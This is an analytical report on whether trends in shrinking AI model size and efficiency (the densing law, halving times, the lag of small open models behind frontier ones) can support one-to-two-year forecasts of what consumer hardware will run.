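# Extrapolating the shrinkage and efficiency gains of AI models: how reliable the trends are for one-to-two-year forecasts

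## What is shrinking, and what exactly is being predicted?

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. For several years, developers have needed fewer of these numbers, less computation and less money to reach any given level of performance. Forecasters fit a curve to this decline and extend it, usually by a year or two, to predict what a single home computer will soon be able to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a year-end review by a research organisation that measures trends in AI, concluded from one such curve that whatever the best models can do will probably be available to everyone, without restrictions, in less than a year, and that this makes regulators' choices harder.

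Several different quantities are falling, though, at different speeds, and people often quote the speed of one as if it held for another.

### Parameters, compute, price and memory

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the model. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion.

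A dense model uses all its parameters to produce every token (a word or a fragment of one). Many large models now use a mixture of experts instead, in which the parameters form separate blocks and a small routing network picks a few blocks for each token. The size of such a model can be given as total parameters, which the machine must store, or as active parameters, which are those used for any one token. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, so it needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense 40-billion-parameter model but nearly nineteen times the memory. A prediction about "a 40-billion-parameter model" is therefore ambiguous, and GLM-5.3 already is one if the number refers to active parameters. The prediction is more interesting for total parameters, because they determine which machines can hold the model.

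Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A common approximation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For a dense model with 40 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula also shows that size and compute can part ways. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the tokens has spent the same compute on a model half the size. Developers do this deliberately, since a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, and the practice has the name overtraining. A fall in size is therefore no proof that the model cost less to make. (Training compute for a given capability has fallen as well, by about six times a year on an estimate from Epoch AI.)

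The price per token is what a provider charges, usually per million tokens. In late 2024, as Erdil noted, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. Part of that drop probably came from smaller models. But the price also includes the provider's margin and the cost of the hardware, so it can fall even if the model doesn't change.

Memory is the simplest of these quantities. It equals the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight to get bytes. A model with 40 billion parameters takes 80 GB at 16 bits per weight and 20 GB at 4 bits. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantization, leaves the number of parameters unchanged but usually lowers quality if engineers push it far enough.

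Running a model takes memory for more than its weights. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated how large a model fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory (29.8 GiB in the binary units that memory reports use). It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GiB for the cache that stores the model's record of an 8,000-token text, and 2 GiB of overhead. The result was about 40 billion parameters, which is a reasonable upper limit for "small". The limit is lower for models that reason at length before answering. They can write 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB and, by the same arithmetic, leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

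### Three predictions that sound alike

"Small models are catching up" can mean that small models will match today's large models, that they will match the large models of their own time, or that the best models will themselves become smaller. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

The efficiency curves describe how smaller models come to match today's large models, which are a fixed target. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) states that after around three months, a model with half the parameters can perform about as well as the current state of the art. Studies of the lag between a frontier model reaching a score and a small model reaching the same score also find that small models catch up. Epoch AI found lags of roughly 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one consumer graphics card.

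The claim that small models match large models of the same date is much stronger, and a steady lag is evidence against it. If F(t) is the best score of any model at time t, and small models reach every score L months later, then the best small model scores F(t − L) at time t. This is below F(t) as long as the frontier keeps rising, so small models keep reaching older records but never catch up.

Epoch AI's data include two small models that roughly matched leading models released six or seven months earlier but scored well below the newest ones. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG AI Research that can run on a good gaming graphics card, came out in July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, but xAI's Grok 4, released six days before EXAONE, scored 87%. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters,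 scored 57.5% in December 2024. It beat the 54% scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, but fell well short of o1, released a week before Phi-4.

Small models would catch up with frontier models only if the lag shrank to zero. One measure hints at movement in that direction. On LM Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, Epoch AI found that the best small open models gained 125 rating points a year, while frontier models gained 80. If both rates held, the small models would eventually catch up. It seems unwise to rely on this, since it is one measure of four and covers about two years. Scores can also converge on a test with a maximum of 100% because the leading models run out of room to improve.

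The best models themselves also shrank for a while. Erdil estimated in December 2024 that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He inferred this mainly from how fast the companies served the models and what they charged, and he warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. He did not expect the shrinkage to last, partly because one of its causes, a correction in how developers divided compute between parameters and data, could happen only once. He gave about 80% odds that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4o.

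Published model sizes have grown since then. Z.ai more than doubled the size of its flagship with GLM-5, to 744 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The programmer Simon Willison recorded Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and its Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion a year later. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so outsiders can only estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers them from how many facts a model can recall. Its estimates of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 circulated widely, but they deserve little confidence because a post titled *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* disputes the quality of the questions and the scoring.

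None of this conflicts with the efficiency curves. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, finds that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but that much of the progress at the top required more expensive models.

### Small models and open models

The word "open" is also confusing. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. It can be any size, and it is not necessarily open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

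The strongest open-weight models are very large. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) that the top three were all mixtures of experts with a trillion parameters or more. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of another trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The table below gives some November 2026 scores on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which combines many tests into one number. The scores come from its pages *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The last column gives the memory needed for the weights alone at 4 bits. A dash means that the page gives no separate count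 of active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 | 1,400 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 | 276 GB |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 318 | 214 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 284 | 60 GB |
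| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | – | 306 | 16.5 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Xhigh) | 27 billion | – | 303 | 13.5 GB |

Some open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its weights would fill more than forty RTX 5090 cards. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size were an average of four months behind closed ones in the first part of 2026. The year before, it had measured a lag of 6 to 12 months for small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports the two kinds of measurement separately. A forecaster who applies the four-month figure to models that run on a home computer will be too optimistic.

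The table also shows that size alone does not determine performance. Nemotron, with 120 billion parameters, scores lower than Qwen, with 27 billion. Efficiency trends therefore track only the best model at each size, or the smallest model at each score.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Equal distances on a logarithmic chart stand for equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 400 billion parameters to 200 billion is as long as the step from 40 billion to 20 billion. A quantity that falls by the same proportion every month therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart instead of a curve. Extrapolation means extending that line past the last data point and reading off a date, which assumes that the monthly proportion will stay the same.

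If N₀ is the size needed today for some score, and h is the halving time in months, the size needed after t months is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h).

A halving time of h months means a yearly reduction by a factor of 2^(12/h). With a halving time of 12 months, the size needed falls by a factor of 2 each year, and with 6 months it falls by a factor of 4. Conversely, a price that falls tenfold a year has a halving time of 12 / log₂(10), or about 3.6 months.

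Xiao and colleagues fitted their trend to capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual size. Their equation is ln(ρ) = At + B, where ρ is the highest density that any model has reached by time t. They found A to be about 0.007, with time evidently in days. Dividing ln 2 by 0.007 gives a doubling time of 99 days, or 3.3 months. Doubling density halves the parameters needed for a fixed score, so the halving time for size is also 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a later version of this estimate, 3.5 months.

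The claim in the running example is that a model with 40 billion total parameters will match today's (late 2026) models with 400 billion, so the target is fixed. The gap on the Progress Index does not look large. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the listed model nearest to 400 billion, scores 318, and the best model under 40 billion scores 306. But we can't tell from those 12 points how long catching up will take, because an index score cannot be read as a ratio of sizes.

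Going from 400 billion to 40 billion is a tenfold reduction, which takes about 3.3 halvings, since log₂(10) is about 3.3. The time required is therefore about 3.3 times the halving time. The table gives this time for the 3.5-month estimate and for two slower rates.

| Halving time | Reduction per year | Time to a tenfold reduction | Size needed after 12 months | Size needed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
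| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 12 months | 37 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months | 122 billion | 37 billion |
| 12 months | 2 times | 40 months | 200 billion | 100 billion |

The forecast depends on the halving time chosen. Each month of error in the halving time moves the predicted date by more than three months, and the plausible halving times differ by much more than a month. At two years, the top row implies that a model with 3.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, would match one of today's with 400 billion. That may happen, but the extrapolation doesn't show where the trend might bend, so a forecaster who accepts the 12-month prediction based on the trend alone has no obvious reason to reject the 24-month one. With a halving time of 7 months, the 12-month prediction is wrong by a factor of three at one year and comes true just before the end of the second.

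## How fast has the model size needed for a given score fallen?

The fastest halving time in the table above, 3.5 months, comes from Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, who named their trend the densing law. They calculated this figure in several steps, some of which are much better supported than others.

### From a score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues convert benchmark scores into model sizes, using a family of reference models that share one design and one training corpus. They do this because scores are not measured in parameters, so dividing a score by a parameter count gives no meaningful result.

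They trained six reference models, with between 0.005 and 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. For each one they measured the loss on the benchmark answers. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better. They then fitted the formula

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it sees more text.

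The next step goes from loss to score. The reference models could not supply it, since most of them did no better than random guessing. The team used stronger models from its own MiniCPM-3 series instead, ranging from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid):

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d.

Here S is the score, and c, γ, l and d are again fitted constants. The curve is flat near the guessing level, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum.

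To place any other model, Xiao and colleagues run both formulas backwards. The model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives a size:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α).

The effective size N̂ is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score after training on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens. Capability density is N̂ divided by the model's real size. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it scores like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have done as well.

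### The line through the records

The team calculated densities for 29 open base models, which are models not yet tuned for chat. It used five benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, and took scores from the developers' technical reports where possible. It then fitted the line ln(ρ) = At + B to the highest density reached by each date, where ρ is density and t is the number of days since the release of Llama-1.

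The preprint's summary gives the 3.3-month doubling time and an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of about 0.93. Its detailed section gives a doubling time of 95 days, an R² of 0.912, and a value for A of 0.0073 rather than 0.007. These differences are too small to matter for a forecast.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the law with two models. Mistral-7B came out on 27 September 2023, and MiniCPM-1-2.4B equalled or slightly beat it on 1 February 2024 with about 35% of the parameters. That is 1.5 halvings in 127 days, or one every 84 days. The fitted line predicts about 40% of the parameters after that interval, so model size fell slightly faster in this example than the trend implies. However, this is only one pair of models, and Xiao's team built the smaller one.

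The law appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The earlier version covered 29 models and gave 3.3 months. The difference adds less than a month to the time needed for a tenfold reduction in model size. It is mildly reassuring that the rate hardly changed with a larger sample, but the same team did both calculations and the two periods largely overlap. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the journal article but still quotes the earlier figures.

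### How much the method can bear

The largest reference model has 0.83 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B, one of the densest models in the preprint, has an effective size of around 27 billion, more than thirty times as large. For a model with 400 billion parameters and a density of 1, the curve must be extrapolated to nearly 500 times the size of the largest reference model. It is also extrapolated in the amount of training data, since the effective size assumes 1 trillion tokens and the largest reference model was trained on at most 50 billion.

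Xiao and colleagues tested part of this. Their sigmoid, fitted on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters from their losses. This supports the step from loss to score, but the step from size to loss remains untested above 0.83 billion parameters. Errors in that step grow when it is inverted to find the effective size, because the bracketed term is raised to the power −1/α. If α were 0.3, for instance, a 10% error in the bracketed term would change the effective size by more than a third.

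An error that multiplied every effective size by the same factor would shift B but not change the growth rate, A. But effective sizes rose over time. Even the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama-1 had an effective size below 6.5 billion, compared with Gemma's 27 billion. An error that grows with effective size therefore affects A, and so the halving time.

High scores cause a different problem. If a benchmark's curve runs from 0 to 100%, the formula above implies that a rise from 97% to 98% changes the inferred loss about six and a half times as much as a rise from 80% to 81%. On a saturated benchmark, a few questions can therefore determine whether a model is rated as equivalent to one with 50 billion parameters or 200 billion. The five benchmarks were already familiar in 2024, and Xiao and colleagues wrote that models would soon do so well on existing tests that new ones would be needed.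 They also wrote that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

The method fails where scores don't rise with size, because a score then no longer corresponds to one effective size. Tan and colleagues report such a case in computer security, where the scores of twelve models peaked at a medium size. But twelve models are weak evidence, and the five benchmarks used for the densing law don't seem to have this problem.

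The fixed 1 trillion tokens matter more, because a developer who trains a small model for ten times as long will raise its density without having found a more efficient method. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. In notes to a critique of another paper, Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the growing amount of computation used to train small models could explain the whole trend. They also object to the tiny in-house reference models and to what they call statistical tricks, but they don't elaborate. Someone who only wants to know what will fit on a home computer doesn't need to know whether the gain came from better methods or longer training. The difference matters for extrapolation, because training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate forever.

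The line follows only the best model at each date. That record can never fall, so a straight line tends to fit it well, and an R² of 0.93 is less impressive than it would be for 29 independent points. Records also become more frequent when more developers release models, and a model trained on some of the test questions is more likely to set one.

The claim that doubling density halves the size needed for a score also assumes that models of every size can reach the record density. Tsinghua University describes this as the law's core hypothesis: models of different sizes, built in the same way and fully trained, should be equally dense. In practice, models with 4 to 9 billion parameters held the records, and Llama-3.1-405B was not among the densest, though it was one of the best open models of its time. In the running example, if today's 400-billion-parameter models have only half the record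 density, a 40-billion-parameter model at the record density needs a fivefold improvement to match them, which would take 8 months instead of 12. It will take longer if nobody can build a 40-billion-parameter model as dense as the best 4-billion-parameter one.

### Has the rate held?

The trend sped up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. On MMLU alone, the daily growth rate, A, rose from 0.0048 before the release to 0.0073 after it, which shortened the doubling time from 144 days to 95. The paper attributes this to increased investment and the spread of good open models.

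They expect the law to hold for "a considerable period", again because of investment. They argue that better models bring large benefits to industry, which attract more money and researchers, and that these produce denser models. They add that AI systems able to do research by themselves might speed this up. This is a reasonable argument for continued progress but a weaker one for a constant halving time, because the rate of progress rose with investment and could slow if investment falls.

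The law cannot have held literally for every score. Mistral-7B is a little over three years old, which is time for nearly eleven halvings of 3.5 months, so the law implies that a model with about 4 million parameters should match it today. The smallest of the reference models was larger than that, and most of the reference models scored at about chance level. The halving time for a fixed score must therefore lengthen at some point as models get very small, though a model with 40 billion parameters is far above that size.

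No independent team seems to have rerun the whole procedure on models from 2026. The nearest thing to a test is in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which draws on open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For several benchmarks, it fits the scores that developers published to model size and release date together, and so estimates how many points models of a fixed size gained per month:

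| Benchmark | Number of models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of a given size have clearly improved on exam and reasoning questions, but not on the recall of facts. The halving time implied by these gains depends on how many points a doubling of size adds. It would be 3.5 months if a doubling added 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 2 points on MMLU. If a doubling added 4 points on MMLU, the halving time on that benchmark would be 7 months. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond probably also comes from models that reason at length before answering, which takes more computation per answer at the same size. The densing law was fitted to base models with simple prompts and does not account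 for this extra computation.

A rougher index shows the effect of benchmark choice even more clearly. AIMultiple, a commercial site, divides the scores of 99 models by the resources they use. Its index rose by 362% in 2025 and by 105% in 2026. But the site switched to a harder group of benchmarks for 2025, and on the older group the index rose by only 48% that year. These figures don't estimate the densing law's rate, because the index uses yearly averages rather than a line through records. But the gap between 48% and 362% in the same year is a good reason to name the benchmarks when quoting any growth rate.

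Supporters of the law have claimed stronger confirmation. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, a promotional article, cites Meta's Muse Spark, which matched the earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. It also cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 88.6 days. Neither result concerns parameter count, and trends in different quantities are not the same trend just because each quantity doubles roughly every three months.

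The 3.5-month figure therefore fairly describes the record models on five older benchmarks up to April 2025. For the running example, it is better treated as the fast end of the range than as the central estimate, because the data behind the 3.5-month figure will be more than two and a half years old when the 12-month forecast falls due in late 2027.

### The size of the frontier models

The forecast's target is "today's 400-billion-parameter models". In December 2024, a model of that size would have been among the largest at the frontier, according to Erdil's analysis for Epoch AI.

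Erdil starts by noting that if parameter counts had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the best models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimates that they had 200 to 400 billion. A forecast that extended the trend when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have been too high by a factor of at least 25 within two years.

The size estimates start from serving speeds. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, and GPT-4 Turbo at 55 at most. Using a model of serving costs on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, Erdil estimated that a model would have to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4 to run as fast as GPT-4o at OpenAI's prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and more expensive, so the guess for its size is higher. The calculation assumes scaled-down copies of GPT-4. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of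 its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, it could have had more parameters in total and still run at the same speed.

Erdil expected the next generation of models, due in the first half of 2025, to return to the size of the original GPT-4 or slightly exceed it. He gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than the original GPT-4. He also gave about 60% odds that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years. He guessed that most customers would not pay for anything much bigger, and that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more time to reason would outperform models with 100 trillion.

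Growth in model size was uneven after that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment, and that GPT-5 broke with OpenAI's habit of making each generation far larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also treats GPT-5 as an exception and says growth will probably resume, but it discusses training compute rather than model size.

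xAI's reported and planned model sizes have gone both up and down. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk planned a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) says that in July 2026 he announced a 2-trillion-parameter successor to the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5. If both reports are right, Grok 4.5 had half as many parameters as Grok 4.

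Parameter counts are more reliable for open models because their developers publish them. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists DeepSeek V4-Pro and LongCat-2.5 at 1.6 trillion parameters each.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | figure used by Erdil |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | estimate from speed and price |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | estimate from speed and price |
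| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Musk |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | published |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | published |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Musk |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | published |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | estimate from factual recall |

The range in the last row comes from the revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which lowers the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 4.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after removing ambiguous questions and correcting the scoring, but they warn against trusting their own estimate too. The method is inherently unstable because, in the revised fit, a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points of accuracy, so each point of error changes the estimated size by about 15%. The method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer,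 which is why it puts Claude Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion parameters.

*Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), from the consultancy Omdia, estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. This five-year average doesn't show the fall that Erdil described or the recovery after it, but it supports his view that the explosive growth of the GPT-3 era would not return soon.

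His 80% forecast can't be settled, since the plausible range for most closed models includes 1.8 trillion parameters. The direction he expected was right for the open models and probably for the closed ones. Nothing so far contradicts the 60% forecast, which runs until about 2028.

This regrowth makes the target in the running example less demanding. A model with 400 billion total parameters is now medium-sized, and the largest open models have up to seven times as many. It is also likely to be a mixture of experts. Llama-3.1-405B used all its parameters for every token, whereas MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which is about the same size, uses 23 billion. A dense model with 40 billion parameters would therefore do more arithmetic per token than MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, and on tasks that depend mainly on computation per token, the real gap may be much smaller than tenfold. The densing law's reference models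 are all dense, so its halving time cannot be applied directly when comparing a dense model with a mixture of experts.

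## How long does frontier performance take to reach a single consumer machine?

Calculating a halving time requires parameter counts, which the developers of the leading closed models keep secret. The lag between a small open model and a closed one can be calculated from scores and release dates alone, even if the closed model's size is unknown. Epoch AI's August 2025 study, the main one of this kind, covers models that fit on one gaming graphics card.

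### The study of gaming graphics cards

Epoch AI set a limit of 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. It then searched two public leaderboards for the strongest open models within these limits. It collected scores on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, LM Arena and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is separate from its Progress Index. For each measure, it fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models and another to those of the best models of any size, then averaged the distance between the lines in months.

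The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena. The first three lags are similar partly because the Intelligence Index includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena, which has the longest lag, is the only one of the four in which people judge the answers. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than the lag on exam benchmarks.

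Small models were gaining rating points on LM Arena faster than frontier models, so the average also obscures a shrinking lag. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 reached 1,382 points in late July 2025. The first frontier model in the data with a higher rating was o1, released less than eight months earlier. By the end of the study, the lag on LM Arena was close to that on the other measures.

Some of the gain came from better hardware. Raising the limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters is a 43% increase, or about half a doubling. That equals a little under two months of progress at a halving time of 3.5 months, and three and a half months at a halving time of 7. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, exceeds the older card's limit of 28 billion parameters. The best model below that limit at the time, Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 69%. The running example fixes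 the size at 40 billion parameters, so a bigger graphics card can't help it come true.

### GPT-4 and o1

Two frontier models in Epoch AI's data show how much the evidence behind a lag can vary. The table gives their scores and those of the small models that came closest. A dash means the data contain no score.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
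| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 31% | – | – | 1,275 |
| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion | April 2024 | 33% | 54% | 13 | 1,201 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | June 2024 | 36% | 57% | 20 | 1,286 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 75% | 84% | 52 | 1,398 |
| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | July 2025 | 74% | 82% | 51 | – |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, 31 billion | July 2025 | 71% | 81% | 53 | 1,382 |

On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium overtook GPT-4 after ten months, with less than a hundredth of the parameters. It led by about four of the 198 questions, and both models scored only slightly above the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Mistral 7B scored 18% in the same data, so scores in this range evidently vary by several points by chance.

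LM Arena gives a different result. Phi-3 Medium was 74 points behind GPT-4, so users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first small model to pass GPT-4 there, fifteen months after the original GPT-4 and a little over a year after the June version. Small models were still making real progress in this period, although the GPQA comparison with GPT-4 is poor evidence of it. Phi-3 Medium scored 54% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing earns only about 10%, compared with 49% for Anthropic's Claude 2 nine months earlier.

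The case of o1 is much stronger. After seven months, EXAONE came within two points of o1 on three measures, with scores far above chance. Two weeks later, Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 beat o1 on the Intelligence Index and came within 16 points of it on LM Arena, a gap at which users would prefer o1 about 52% of the time. Neither small model matched o1 on every measure, but a forecast of near-parity within eight months would have been right.

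The lag can differ a lot between tests, even for a single small model. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, just above the 60% scored by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 52%, while that version of Claude scored 77%.

### Readings since August 2025

The study's data end in August 2025, with GPT-5 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no newer study of consumer graphics cards, so more recent estimates must come from other data.

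The Progress Index can be used to estimate how far small models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 as the first closed model to score 323, 177 days before 3 December 2026. The best model under 40 billion parameters in November, Nanbeige4.3-33B, scored 306. Closed models reached 306 no later than they reached 323, so the best small model was at least about six months behind. This agrees with the 2025 study but sets no upper limit on the lag.

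MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the running example, has 428 billion parameters and scores 318, a level that closed models had passed by June 2026. If small models still take 6 to 12 months to match the frontier, one of them should reach 318 between December 2026 and June 2027, earlier than even the 3.5-month halving time implies. This forecast is easier to meet because MiniMax-M3.1-Flash was already behind the frontier when it came out, so small models have had part of the time they need. The forecast also covers only one index, and parity on every kind of task should take longer.

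Another estimate comes from Qwen3.6 27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. *The LLM Time Machine*, a website about running models at home, lists its scores as 88% on GPQA Diamond and 86% on MMLU-Pro. No model in Epoch AI's data had reached 88% on GPQA Diamond by August 2025, which implies a lag of less than nine months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 86% on MMLU-Pro in March 2025, which implies a lag of thirteen months. The MMLU-Pro estimate is sensitive to small differences in score because frontier scores on that benchmark had almost stopped rising. The lag would have been eleven months if Qwen3.6 27B had scored one point higher, and more than sixteen if it had scored two points lower.

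Mozilla's September 2026 update of its report on open AI compares scores by hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, 10 points below the top, and the best on a single GPU scored 40, more than doubling the gap to 23 points. These gaps are in points rather than months, and a single GPU can mean a data-centre chip with far more memory than a gaming card.

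Such forecasts don't always assume the fastest rate. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, like GLM-5 and GLM-5.3, matching it with a 40-billion-parameter model would take 4.2 halvings of the parameter count, or one every 4.3 months.

### Ten to 47 on a laptop

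*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory could run at 5 tokens per second or faster. The best model's score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and contrasts it with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months.

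The arithmetic is right, since 47 is 4.7 times 10, or 2.23 doublings. But a score of 20 on an index of test results doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10, so doubling a score has no clear meaning, unlike doubling a number of transistors. The doubling time also depends heavily on where the series starts. In Epoch AI's data, which use an older version of the index, small models went from 1 point (Mistral 7B, October 2023) to 53 (Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, July 2025), a doubling every 3.8 months. Starting from Phi-3 Medium's 13 points in April 2024 gives 7.5 months. The models improved at the same speed in both calculations, but the first gives a shorter doubling time because it starts close to zero.

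A score of 47 that doubles every 10.7 months would reach 102 in May 2027, above the index's maximum of 100. The article predicts roughly 75, which doesn't follow from its own doubling rate. If the score instead kept gaining the same number of points each year as before, it would reach about 65.

The series also isn't evidence that models shrank. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion total parameters, four times as many as Llama 3 70B. It fits in the same amount of laptop memory because a programmer compressed most of its weights to about 2 bits each. It still takes 81 GB, twice as much as Llama at 4 bits, which takes about 40 GB.

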